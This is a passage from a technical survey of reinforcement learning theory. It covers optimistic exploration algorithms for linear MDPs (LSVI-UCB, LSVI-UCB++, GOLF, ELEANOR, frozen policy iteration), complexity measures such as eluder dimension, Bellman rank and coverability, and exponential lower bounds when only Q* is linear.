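so the required sample size grows as $1/\Delta^2$, as it does in the lower bound. With continuous actions there is usually no gap. For linear $Q^*$, Liu and colleagues replace it with the condition that the value falls by at least a fixed power of the distance as the chosen feature vector moves away from the best one, along with a smoothness condition on the value of every policy.

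The other condition is regularization, which subtracts from the objective, at each step, $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy's action probabilities from those of a reference policy. The optimal policy then changes smoothly with the value function, so a small error in the values causes only a small change in the actions. Liu and colleagues prove that a sample size of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, where the best earlier result needed $1/\varepsilon^4$. They measure the loss in the regularized objective, and the constants are large. With $H=10$ and $\alpha=1$, the bound multiplies $\sqrt{D(M^*)}$ by about 120,000. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the objective closer to the original one but makes this factor larger.

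## Exploring with bonuses in linear MDPs

A learner that can act in the environment can fill gaps in its data by visiting the neglected states and actions itself. To do this, it reverses the sign in the pessimistic rule, adding the margin of error to each estimate and picking the action with the highest total. In the earlier example with 101 actions, the 100 actions with one sample each have upper bounds of around 4, compared with 0.6 for the good action, so the learner tries them first. Each try shrinks the margin. An action with mean 0 can have the highest total only while its margin is at least 0.25, so the learner drops it after at most about 270 samples (slightly more once the margins allow for repeated checking). If one of the rare actions had mean 2, the learner would find it.

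Theorists usually measure such learners by their regret over $K$ episodes,

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\big],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$. If regret grows as $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode falls as $1/\sqrt K$. A policy drawn at random from the $K$ policies has this average loss, so a regret bound also gives a sample size for finding a good policy.

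### LSVI-UCB

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, apply this rule to linear MDPs with episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm is least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds (LSVI-UCB). It was the first to learn linear MDPs without a simulator in both polynomial time and a polynomial number of samples. Before episode $k$ it runs the backward ridge regressions of pessimistic value iteration on the data from the earlier episodes, with the same matrix $\Lambda_h=I+\sum\phi\phi^\top$ and fitted weights $w_h$. It then adds a bonus where the pessimistic method subtracts a penalty:

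$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\big\{\phi(s,a)^\top w_h+\beta\,b_h(s,a),\,H\big\},\qquad b_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

The maximum over actions, $V_h(s)=\max_aQ_h(s,a)$, supplies the labels for the step before.

During the episode, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q_h$ at every step, without random exploration, and adds the $H$ new transitions to the data. The quantity $1/b_h^2$ acts as an effective number of samples in the direction $\phi(s,a)$.

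The regression labels contain the bonuses of later steps, so uncertainty near the end of an episode raises the estimated values at the start. The agent therefore plans a route to the states it knows least about. Suppose an environment has two states per step, on track and off track. One of two actions keeps the agent on track, the other takes it off track for good, and only an agent still on track after the last step earns a reward of 1. With 50 steps, uniformly random actions reach the reward about once in $10^{15}$ episodes. Four one-hot features per step are enough to represent this environment, so the bound for LSVI-UCB, derived below, is about 1.6 billion episodes for a loss of at most 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

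### Why the regret stays small

The proof first shows that, with high probability, every regression is accurate to within its bonus. For all states, actions, steps and episodes,

$$\big|\phi(s,a)^\top w_h-(\mathcal TV_{h+1})(s,a)\big|\le\beta\,b_h(s,a),$$

where $\mathcal TV_{h+1}$ is the expected reward plus the expected next value. Optimism follows by induction from the last step. If $V_{h+1}$ is at least the optimal value everywhere, its backup is at least $Q^*_h$, and $Q_h$ is at least that backup.

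The agent's loss in an episode is therefore at most the estimated value of its policy minus the true value. At each step the estimate exceeds the backup by at most $2\beta b_h$, and adding these excesses along the trajectory gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_k)\le2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi_k}\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

This bound has the same form as the one for pessimistic value iteration, but its expectation is over $\pi_k$, the policy the agent runs, rather than the optimal policy, which may never have generated any of the data. Whenever the bound is large, the agent is visiting feature directions it has little data on, and each visit makes the next bonus in that direction smaller.

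The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen. Each new feature vector multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda_h$ by $1+b_h^2$. The table shows one step of a problem with two features over five episodes, starting from $\Lambda=I$.

| Episode | Feature vector | $b^2$ | Determinant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,\,0)$ | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | $(1,\,0)$ | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | $(0,\,1)$ | 1 | 6 |
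| 4 | $(0.6,\,0.8)$ | 0.44 | 8.64 |
| 5 | $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ | 0.39 | 12 |

In episode 2 the direction has already been seen, and $b^2$ halves. In episode 3 a new direction raises it back to 1. By episode 5 both directions have been seen, and no feature vector of length 1 can have a large $b^2$ again. Since $x\le2\ln(1+x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, the sum of the $b^2$ is at most twice the logarithm of the final determinant. Here the sum is 3.3 and the bound is 5.0.

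The determinant itself grows slowly. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ add up to at most $d+K$, and the determinant is at most $(1+K/d)^d$. For any sequence of features, then,

$$\sum_{k=1}^Kb_k^2\le2d\ln(1+K/d).$$

With two features, the sum is at most 25 after 1,000 episodes and 43 after 100,000, so the bound on the root-mean-square of $b$ falls from 0.16 to 0.02.

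By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the $b_k$ at one step is at most $\sqrt{2dK\ln(1+K/d)}$. Multiplying by $2\beta$ and by the $H$ steps bounds the regret, apart from a smaller term for the randomness of individual trajectories. Jin and colleagues use $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\delta)}$ for a constant $c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{d^3H^4K},$$

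up to logarithms. This holds for any number of states and actions, even if an adversary picks the starting state of each episode. Dividing by $K$ gives an average loss of $\varepsilon$ after about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. (The paper itself gives $d^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which does not follow from its regret bound.) With 20 features, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 80 million episodes, the same number as for pessimistic value iteration, but without any assumption about coverage.

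Small errors in the linear model cause limited extra loss. If the transition probabilities are within $\zeta$ of linear in total variation distance, and the rewards are within $\zeta$ of linear, a slightly larger bonus keeps this loss at about $\zeta dH^2$ per episode. In the example, the loss is 0.2 for $\zeta=0.0001$, where the largest value is 10.

### What it costs to cover the bonus

The factor $d$ in $\beta$ is larger than ordinary regression would suggest. For a value function $V$ fixed in advance, let $\varepsilon_\tau$ be the difference between $V$ at the observed next state and its expectation. A self-normalized concentration inequality then bounds the accumulated noise:

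$$\Big(\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\varepsilon_\tau\Big)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Big(\sum_\tau\phi_\tau\varepsilon_\tau\Big)\lesssim H^2\Big(d\ln(1+K/d)+\ln\frac1\delta\Big).$$

The bound holds for all episodes at once, even though the agent chooses its features in response to earlier results. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error at any state and action is at most about $H\sqrt d\,b$, so $\beta$ of order $H\sqrt d$ would be enough.

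But $V_{h+1}$ comes from the same data, so, as in fitted Q-iteration, the logarithm of a covering number joins the terms in brackets. Each value function that the algorithm could produce depends on the weights $w$ and, through the bonus, on the $d\times d$ matrix $\Lambda$. Jin and colleagues prove that the logarithm is at most

$$d\ln\Big(1+\frac{4L}{\epsilon}\Big)+d^2\ln\Big(1+\frac{8\sqrt d\,\beta^2}{\epsilon^2}\Big),$$

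where $L$ bounds the length of the weights and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy of the cover. With 20 features, 10 steps, a million episodes, $\beta=200$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the weights contribute about 300 and the matrix about 7,500. The $d^2$ term raises $\beta$ from order $H\sqrt d$ to order $Hd$. This adds a factor of $\sqrt d$ to the regret and a factor of $d$ to the number of episodes.

### Weighting the regression by variance

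He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, remove this factor and one factor of $H$ from the leading term of the sample size. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, has a regret of order

$$d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8,$$

up to logarithms. Its first term matches a lower bound that Zhou and colleagues proved in 2021.

The saving in $H$ comes from weighting each transition in the regression by the inverse of its estimated variance. The next value can have a variance of up to order $H^2$ at any single step, which would add up to $H^3$ over $H$ steps. But for a fixed policy, the expected variances add up to the variance of the whole return, which is at most of order $H^2$. A bonus based on the estimated variance reflects this smaller total, while the LSVI-UCB bonus is set for the worst case at every step.

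To save the factor of $d$, He and colleagues split the estimated value function into $V^*$ and the remaining gap. Only the noise from the gap needs a cover, because $V^*$ does not depend on the data. The gap shrinks as the agent learns, so its contribution ends up smaller.

The weights stay valid in later episodes only if the gap never grows. The algorithm ensures this by taking the minimum of each new estimate and the previous one. Taking this minimum in every episode would make the value functions too complicated to cover, so the algorithm updates them only when the determinant of some $\Lambda_h$ has doubled, which happens at most about $dH\ln K$ times. LSVI-UCB+, an earlier variance-weighted method from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022), was meant to keep the gap from growing in a different way. He et al. found an error in its proof,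 which a later version fixed by using the same rare updates.

The rare updates also reduce computation. LSVI-UCB takes about $d^2|\mathcal A|HK^2$ operations and LSVI-UCB++ about $d^4|\mathcal A|H^3K$, so LSVI-UCB++ takes fewer once $K$ exceeds $d^2H^2$, which is 40,000 episodes in the example.

For the same target as before, the leading term requires $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$, or 400,000 episodes instead of 80 million. But the second term is about $10^{17}$, so the LSVI-UCB++ bound falls below the LSVI-UCB bound only after about $2\times10^{26}$ episodes. The result settles the best possible rate for very large $K$, but it can't be used to choose how many episodes to collect.

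### Other objectives and other data

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) extends optimistic exploration to problems where the objective is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state-action pair, rather than the expected return. One example is the entropy of the visits, which is highest when they are spread evenly. These objectives have no fixed reward, and the best policy may have to randomize, so greedy value iteration does not apply.

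For objectives that are functions of a policy's visit frequencies, one algorithm estimates those frequencies for the current policy and uses the gradient of the objective at the estimate as a temporary reward. It then evaluates the policy with a bonus and takes a policy-gradient step. In linear MDPs it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, the same dependence on $\epsilon$ as for ordinary returns, up to an error that depends on how expressive the policy class is. This is the first sample-size guarantee for such objectives in linear MDPs.

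Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, add logged data from a similar environment. In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probability is $\phi(s'\mid s,a)^\top\theta$. The features also depend on the next state, so the learner has to estimate only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$. In a linear MDP, the unknown function $\psi$ can have infinitely many free values.

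Their algorithm keeps one estimate from online data alone and one that also uses the log, and uses whichever is more reliable. Its regret is never of higher order than the $dH^2\sqrt K$ of the online method it builds on. The regret grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$ if the log is large, covers the features well and comes from a similar enough environment. The learner must know a bound on how much the two environments differ. Zhang and Sinclair also advise against pessimism when processing the log, because the best policies in the two environments may differ.

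### Why pseudo-dimension does not measure exploration

The elliptical potential lemma is specific to linear functions. For other classes, a small pseudo-dimension is not enough to make exploration easy. A counterexample is the binary tree of Du and colleagues, with a reward of 1 at one of its $2^H$ final state-action pairs. The function class has one function for each final pair, equal to 1 on the path to that pair and 0 elsewhere. One of these functions is $Q^*$, and the class is also Bellman complete if each step has its own copy of it.

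The pseudo-dimension is 1. Shattering two state-action pairs requires a path that contains both, so one of them comes earlier on that path. Every path through the later pair also passes through the earlier one, so no function is 1 at the later pair alone.

Yet the agent sees the reward of only one final pair per episode, so finding the reward with probability 1/2 takes at least $2^{H-1}$ episodes, or about 500 million at $H=30$. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, recall a similar general lower bound, of order $|\mathcal A|^H$, for classes with a small log-cardinality. Pseudo-dimension controls the average error under a fixed distribution. Under uniform data, the function that is 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of only $2^{-H}$ at the last step, so it would count as a good fit in regression, but the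 agent has to find the single pair where it is wrong.

### Eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to count how often a learner can be surprised. A point $z$ is $\epsilon$-independent of $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if the class contains two functions $f$ and $g$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2\le\epsilon^2\qquad\text{but}\qquad f(z)-g(z)>\epsilon.$$

The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is $\epsilon'$-independent of the points before it, for some $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$. In the tree, it is $2^H-1$ at the last step, because after any set of final pairs has given zero reward, the functions for the next pair and another untried pair agree on all the earlier data but disagree at the next pair.

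For linear functions, the determinant argument gives a bound. Suppose that the difference between any two weight vectors has length at most $B$, and add $(\epsilon/B)^2I$ to the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the earlier points. An independent point then has $b^2>1/2$, so it multiplies the determinant by at least 1.5, and the length $n$ of the sequence satisfies

$$n\ln1.5\le d\ln\Big(1+\frac{nB^2}{d\epsilon^2}\Big).$$

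The eluder dimension is therefore of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors, which matter in practice. With $d=20$, $B=45$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound on $n$ is about 780.

The eluder dimension can also overstate the difficulty of exploration. Functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold have an infinite eluder dimension because, if the points move steadily to the left, thresholds just to either side of each new point agree on all the earlier points. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) compares it with the star number, which tests each point against all the others, not only the earlier ones. The star number is never larger and can be arbitrarily smaller. For thresholds it is 2, because only the points next to the true threshold can be singled out, while in the tree it is still $2^H-1$. For classes of yes-or-no policies, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* proves that a version of the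 eluder dimension is finite exactly when both the star number and the threshold dimension are finite. The threshold dimension is the length of the longest sequence of points on which the class behaves like thresholds.

### Bellman rank

Jiang and colleagues measure the environment and the function class together. Imagine a matrix for each step with one row for each function $f$ and one column for each policy $\pi$ that is greedy for some function in the class. Each entry is the average Bellman error of $f$ over the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits at that step. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of these matrices. (In the original definition, the action at that step comes from the greedy policy of $f$.)

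In a linear MDP with a linear class, the Bellman error of $f$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top v_f$ for some vector $v_f$, so the entry is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)]^\top v_f,$$

and the rank is at most $d$. In the tree it is at least $2^H-1$, because trying one final pair exposes only the function that predicted a reward there.

OLIVE, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, repeatedly picks the remaining function that predicts the highest value at the start and runs its greedy policy. If the policy's return matches the prediction, the policy is nearly optimal. If not, the function has a large Bellman error at some step, and OLIVE discards every function with a large average error at that step on the policy's data. Any later function that fails at the same step had a small average error on the earlier policies' data, so its own policy must correspond to a new direction. With rank $M$, this can happen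 only about $M$ times per step.

When rewards add up to at most 1 per episode, a finite class needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{M^2H^3|\mathcal A|\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

OLIVE requires the class to contain $Q^*$ but not to be complete. It has to search through the whole class, so it serves as a proof that learning is possible rather than a practical method.

### Bellman eluder dimension

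Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, apply the definition of eluder dimension to the Bellman errors of the function class, with distributions over state-action pairs in place of single points. A distribution is independent of earlier ones if some Bellman error has a small average under each of them and a large average under the new one. The dimension is the smaller of two values, one computed with the distributions that greedy policies produce and the other with single state-action pairs.

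A Bellman rank of $M$ implies a Bellman eluder dimension of order $M$, up to logarithms. For complete classes, the Bellman eluder dimension is never larger than the eluder dimension. It can be at most 5 even when the Bellman rank and the eluder dimension are both arbitrarily large. For a linear MDP, it is of order $d$, up to logarithms.

The accompanying algorithm, GOLF, keeps the same kind of set of consistent functions as Bellman-consistent pessimism, but it takes the function with the highest starting value and follows its greedy policy. For a complete class with Bellman eluder dimension $D$ and covering number $N$, and with rewards adding up to at most 1, its regret is of order

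$$H\sqrt{DK\ln N}.$$

For linear functions both $D$ and $\ln N$ are of order $d$, so the regret bound is $dH\sqrt K$, or $dH^2\sqrt K$ when the reward at each step can be as large as 1. This is smaller than the LSVI-UCB bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$, because GOLF adds no bonus to its functions and so only has to cover linear functions. In the example with 20 features, the number of episodes needed falls from 80 million to 4 million. However, no computationally efficient way to find the most optimistic function is known in general.

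### Coverability

Coverability is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data distribution could achieve for all policies at once:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_h\ \min_\mu\ \max_{\pi,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\max_\pi d_h^\pi(s,a),$$

where $d_h^\pi$ is the distribution of state-action pairs at step $h$ under $\pi$. To see why the two expressions are equal, note that if no ratio exceeds $C$, then $\max_\pi d_h^\pi\le C\mu$ at every pair, and adding these up shows that the sum is at most $C$. Choosing $\mu$ proportional to $\max_\pi d_h^\pi$ achieves this value.

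*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that GOLF has regret of order $H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}K\ln|\mathcal F|}$, up to logarithms, if the class is complete. The algorithm does not need to know the best distribution $\mu$, so an optimistic learner can do well without being given good data, as long as such data could exist. The paper leaves open whether completeness can be replaced by the weaker assumption that the class contains $Q^*$.

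Coverability depends on the environment, not on the function class. In the 50-step example with on-track and off-track states, it is 4, because all mistakes lead to the same state. In the tree, it is $2^H$, because every path ends in a different state. In the earlier example where noise spreads the next state over a window of width 0.1, coverability is at most $10|\mathcal A|$, even with infinitely many states and without assuming linearity. For a single decision with a linear reward and continuous actions, coverability is infinite, although the eluder dimension is of order $d$.

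| Measure | Linear MDP, $d$ features | Binary tree, $H$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-dimension | $d$ | 1 |
| Eluder dimension | order $d$ | $2^H-1$ |
| Bellman rank | at most $d$ | at least $2^H-1$ |
| Bellman eluder dimension | order $d$ | at least $2^H-1$ |
| Coverability | at most $d\lvert\mathcal A\rvert$ | $2^H$ |

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses coverability to bound the sample size when the learner sees a reward only at the end of each trajectory. Earlier bounds for a related problem, learning from human preferences between trajectories, depended on coverability over whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. The 50-step example has $2^{50}$ action sequences.

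## Exploring and planning under weaker feature conditions

The bonus in LSVI-UCB works because in a linear MDP the Bellman backup of any function is linear in the features. Weaker feature conditions do not guarantee this. A learner may then need few episodes but have no efficient way to compute what to do next.

### Why quadratic bonuses fail under completeness

Under linear Bellman completeness, the Bellman backup of a value function that includes the LSVI-UCB bonus may not be linear in the features, because the bonus contains a square root. The penalty in pessimistic value iteration can cause the same problem.

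For example, suppose every state at the last step has a position $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, a single action, and features $(1,x)$. One step earlier, the agent can stay or jump, and both actions have features $(1,0)$. Staying leads to $x=0$, and jumping leads to $x=1$ or $x=-1$ with equal probability. After either action, the average next value of the linear function $\theta_1+\theta_2x$ is $\theta_1$, so the class is complete.

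Suppose that $\Lambda=N I$ at the last step. The bonus is then $\beta/\sqrt N$ at $x=0$ and $1.41\,\beta/\sqrt N$ at $x=\pm1$. The expected next bonus therefore differs between two actions with identical features, so no linear function of the features can represent it. If most of the data come from staying, the regression underestimates the bonus after a jump. The optimism proof then fails, because it requires an estimate at least as large as the backup for every action. This example cannot occur in a linear MDP, where actions with identical features must lead to the same distribution over next states.

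### Optimism through the weights

ELEANOR, the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues, avoids the problem by adding the margin of error to the weights instead of the function. Before each episode it searches over all sequences of weight vectors that satisfy

$$\theta_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum\phi\,\big(r+\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta_{h+1}\big)+\xi_h,\qquad \xi_h^\top\Lambda_h\xi_h\le\beta^2,$$

and picks the sequence with the highest value in the starting state. At a single state and action, $\phi^\top\xi_h$ can be as large as $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$, which is the LSVI-UCB bonus. But the same $\xi_h$ applies to every state at step $h$, so each estimated Q-function stays linear.

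With high probability, the weights of $Q^*$ satisfy the constraints, so the chosen sequence has a starting value at least as high as the optimal one. The elliptical potential lemma then gives a regret of order $dH^2\sqrt K$, the same as for GOLF. In the running example, with 20 features and 10 steps, reaching the target loss of 1 takes about 4 million episodes.

The search is the difficult part because the starting value is neither convex nor concave in the weights and can have many local maxima. Each label contains a maximum over actions, which is convex in $\theta_{h+1}$, and the regression adds these labels with positive and negative coefficients. The weight vectors for one step can be divided into regions according to which action has the higher estimated value in each state. With 1,000 logged next states, two actions and 20 features, there can be as many as $10^{40}$ regions. Within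 a region the labels are linear and the search is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the best region. Golowich and Moitra point out that OLIVE and GOLF, which are also optimistic about whole functions, require nonconvex optimization even for linear classes.

### Polynomial-time algorithms for special cases

Golowich and Moitra went back to bonuses and designed some that have linear backups. Such functions exist because completeness makes the expected value of $\max_a\phi(s',a)^\top\theta$ linear for every $\theta$, so sums of these maxima have linear expectations too. For example, adding the maxima for $\theta$ and $-\theta$ gives

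$$\max_a\phi(s',a)^\top\theta-\min_a\phi(s',a)^\top\theta,$$

which is never negative and is large in states where the choice of action matters most in the direction $\theta$. The bonuses in the paper are more elaborate. The algorithm uses them while choosing a policy step by step from the end of the episode, with the policy for later steps held fixed.

The resulting algorithm learns an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with

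$$\Big(\frac{Hd|\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(|\mathcal A|)}$$

samples and operations. This is polynomial for any fixed number of actions, but the exponent grows with that number. Even if the exponent were exactly $|\mathcal A|$, the running example would take 160,000 samples with two actions, $4\times10^{11}$ with four and $10^{33}$ with ten. ELEANOR's sample bound does not depend on the number of actions, so here the learner pays for easier computation with more samples.

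The other approach is to restrict the transitions. In *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics*, Wu, Sekhari and colleagues allow random starting states, random rewards and many actions, but each action in a given state must lead to a single next state. Their algorithm adds random noise to the fitted weights only in directions that the data do not contain, which produces optimism there and leaves the estimates for observed data unchanged. It relies on an oracle that finds the state and action that maximize $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$ for a given $\theta$. An online learner can rarely implement this oracle, since the maximum includes states it has never visited.

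Mhammedi and colleagues remove this oracle. Their algorithm needs only the best action in a given state, which a learner with finitely many actions can find by trying each one. It builds a small set of policies whose average features span those of all other policies. Such a set is called a barycentric spanner. It consists of $d$ vectors $w_1,\dots,w_d$ such that every other vector in the collection equals

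$$w=\sum_{i=1}^d\beta_iw_i\qquad\text{with }|\beta_i|\le C.$$

Choosing the $d$ vectors whose determinant is largest in absolute value gives $C=1$, because replacing $w_i$ with $w$ multiplies the determinant by $\beta_i$ and can't increase its absolute value, so $|\beta_i|\le 1$.

The spanner is useful because the value functions of greedy linear policies are linear under completeness. The average value of following any policy up to step $h$ and a greedy linear policy afterwards is therefore linear in the average feature vector at step $h$. The learner can estimate this value for the $d$ spanning policies and extend the estimates to all other policies. With $d=20$ and $C=2$, if the estimates for the spanning policies are within 0.01 of the true values, the estimate for any other policy is within 0.4.

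The algorithm builds a spanner for each step in turn. It then estimates the weights of the immediate rewards and plans as if the rewards were noiseless. The number of samples and the amount of computation are polynomial in $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

In other problems with random transitions, methods of this kind ignore states that every policy is unlikely to reach, treating them as ending the episode with no further reward. Under completeness, this can put backups outside the function class. In the example with staying and jumping, ignoring the state $x=1$ changes the expected next value from $\theta_1$ to $(\theta_1-\theta_2)/2$ after jumping but leaves it at $\theta_1$ after staying, although the two actions have the same features. FRANCIS, an earlier polynomial-time algorithm by Zanette and colleagues, handles random transitions by assuming that each feature direction can be reached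 by some policy, so it doesn't need to ignore any states.

In July 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues described the case with random transitions, many actions and no such assumption as open, and no later paper appears to settle it. Golowich and Moitra give no evidence that the general problem is hard, and leave open whether a better algorithm or a lower bound exists.

### When every policy has a linear value function

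Completeness can fail even when $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy, so the learner cannot rely on value iteration. In 2023 Weisz, György and Szepesvári gave the first online algorithm for this setting that needs only polynomially many episodes. It learns to skip states where the choice of action hardly matters, an idea Tkachuk and colleagues later used offline. Like ELEANOR, it optimizes over a large set of plausible value functions, and no efficient implementation is known.

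Mhammedi's *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* (2025) replaces this search with calls to a cost-sensitive classifier. The classifier takes a list of states with a cost for each action and returns the policy in a given class with the lowest total cost. Practitioners have fast heuristics for this task, but it can be NP-hard in the worst case.

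A local simulator solves the computational problem. The 2022 algorithms of Yin and colleagues and of Weisz and colleagues run policy iteration with returns as labels. Before adding a state-action pair to the data, they run the policy from it several times to check that the states it leads to are well explored. If one is not, they restart from that state. An online learner cannot do this, because in a large state space it may never see the same state twice.

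Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, give an efficient online algorithm for deterministic transitions, with random rewards and starting states. This covers many standard benchmarks, such as the pole on a cart, where the randomness comes mainly from the starting position. A state-action pair counts as covered if its bonus $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$ is below a threshold $\bar\varepsilon$. Each episode then works as follows:

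- In a state with an uncovered action, the agent takes such an action. In all other states it acts greedily on its current estimates.
- After the episode, the learner finds the last step at which the agent took an uncovered action. It adds only that pair to the data, with the sum of the rewards from that step on as the label.
- The learner freezes the policy in every state whose actions are all covered.

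After the recorded step, the trajectory passes only through frozen states. Running the policy again from the recorded pair would produce the same path, so the label remains valid after later policy updates. In ordinary policy iteration, by contrast, a label collected under an old policy estimates the wrong Q-function once the policy changes.

The recorded labels are also valid for a hypothetical policy that acts optimally in all uncovered states and follows the frozen choices elsewhere. Its value function is also linear, so the fitted function approximates it accurately at all covered pairs. This policy is therefore nearly optimal. In an episode without uncovered actions, the agent behaves like this policy and so has small regret. Every other episode adds a pair to the data, and the elliptical potential lemma limits these additions to about $d/\bar\varepsilon^2$ per step, up to logarithmic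 factors.

With random transitions, a state-action pair can lead to many paths, and freezing the policy along one path still lets it change on the others. Xia, Qiu and Tong (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration for MDPs with Stochastic Transitions under Linear Qπ Realizability*, therefore freeze the policy one whole step at a time, starting with the last. While the learner explores step $h$, it uses a fixed reference policy for the earlier steps. It moves on to step $h-1$ when it has covered all of step $h$, or when many consecutive episodes have added no new information. States that the reference policy rarely reaches may remain unexplored, so the guarantee requires the density ratio between the optimal policy and the reference policy to be at most $C^*$.

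The table compares the resulting bounds, up to constants and logarithms, for $d=20$, $H=10$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $C^*=5$.

| Algorithm | Limitation | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisz and colleagues (2023) | no efficient implementation | $d^7H^{11}/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^{20}$ |
| Ke and colleagues | deterministic transitions | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $4\times10^6$ |
| Xia and colleagues | needs a good reference policy | $d^2H^7C^*/\varepsilon^3$ | $2\times10^{10}$ |

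The algorithms also differ in how much error in the features they tolerate. Weisz and colleagues require the value functions to be within about $\varepsilon^2/(d^6H^8)$ of linear, which is $10^{-16}$ in the example, while Xia and colleagues allow about $\varepsilon/(\sqrt d\,H)$, or 0.02. However, the method of Xia and colleagues depends heavily on the reference policy. If that policy chooses actions uniformly at random, $C^*$ can be as large as $|\mathcal A|^H$, about a million for four actions and ten steps. Xia and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could do without the coverage assumption.

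For fixed datasets, *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) addresses the same computational gap, which Tkachuk and colleagues' trajectory-based algorithms had left open.

### When only the optimal value function is linear

If only $Q^*$ is linear, the number of samples needed can be exponential. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved this for online learning with a construction in which the agent must find one hidden action among a huge number.

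Take $m$ unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_m$ in $\mathbb R^d$ whose inner products all lie between $-1/4$ and $1/4$. Random vectors of signs, scaled to length 1, show that $m$ can be as large as $e^{d/64}$, or about six million for $d=1{,}000$. There is one state and one action for each vector, plus a final state that pays nothing. One of the actions, $*$, is special, and the learner does not know which. In state $i$ the agent can take any action $j\ne i$. Let

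$$p_{ij}=v_i^\top v_j+\tfrac12,$$

which lies between $1/4$ and $3/4$. Before the last step, the actions work as follows:

| Action in state $i$ | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $j\ne*$ | $-p_{ij}/2$ | state $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, otherwise the final state |
| $*$ | $p_{i*}$ | the final state |

At the last step, action $j$ pays $p_{ij}\,v_j^\top v_*$.

The features are $\phi(i,j)=p_{ij}v_j$, and $Q^*$ is linear with weights $v_*$. To check this, suppose that the optimal value of state $j$ is $p_{j*}=v_j^\top v_*+1/2$, which the agent gets by taking the special action. Any other action $j$ in state $i$ is then worth

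$$-\tfrac12p_{ij}+p_{ij}\big(v_j^\top v_*+\tfrac12\big)=p_{ij}\,v_j^\top v_*=\phi(i,j)^\top v_*.$$

This is at most $3/16$, while the special action is worth at least $1/4$, so the special action is the best. The value gap is at least $1/16$ in every state the agent can reach.

Until the agent takes the special action or survives to the last step, its observations don't depend on which action is special. Each action ends the episode with probability at least $1/4$, so the agent tries at most four actions per episode on average, and its chance of reaching the last of 60 steps is below 1 in 23 million. With 1,000 features, finding the special action with probability $1/2$ takes about 700,000 episodes, and an agent that has not found it earns almost nothing. In general, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially in the smaller of $d$ and $H$.

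### Which extra assumptions help

The construction already has a value gap, so assuming one does not help the online learner. A simulator does help, because the last-step rewards are $\phi^\top v_*$ and 1,000 queries with linearly independent features determine $v_*$. Even a local simulator is enough, because when an action ends the episode, the learner can return to the previous state and try again. This takes at most four attempts per step on average, and the learner reaches the last step after about 240 attempts.

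But a simulator alone is not enough in general. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) proved that when only $Q^*$ is linear, even choosing a good first action in one given state can take a number of queries exponential in the smaller of $d$ and $H$. The gaps between action values in their problems shrink exponentially with the horizon, so noise hides them even when the learner can query any state.

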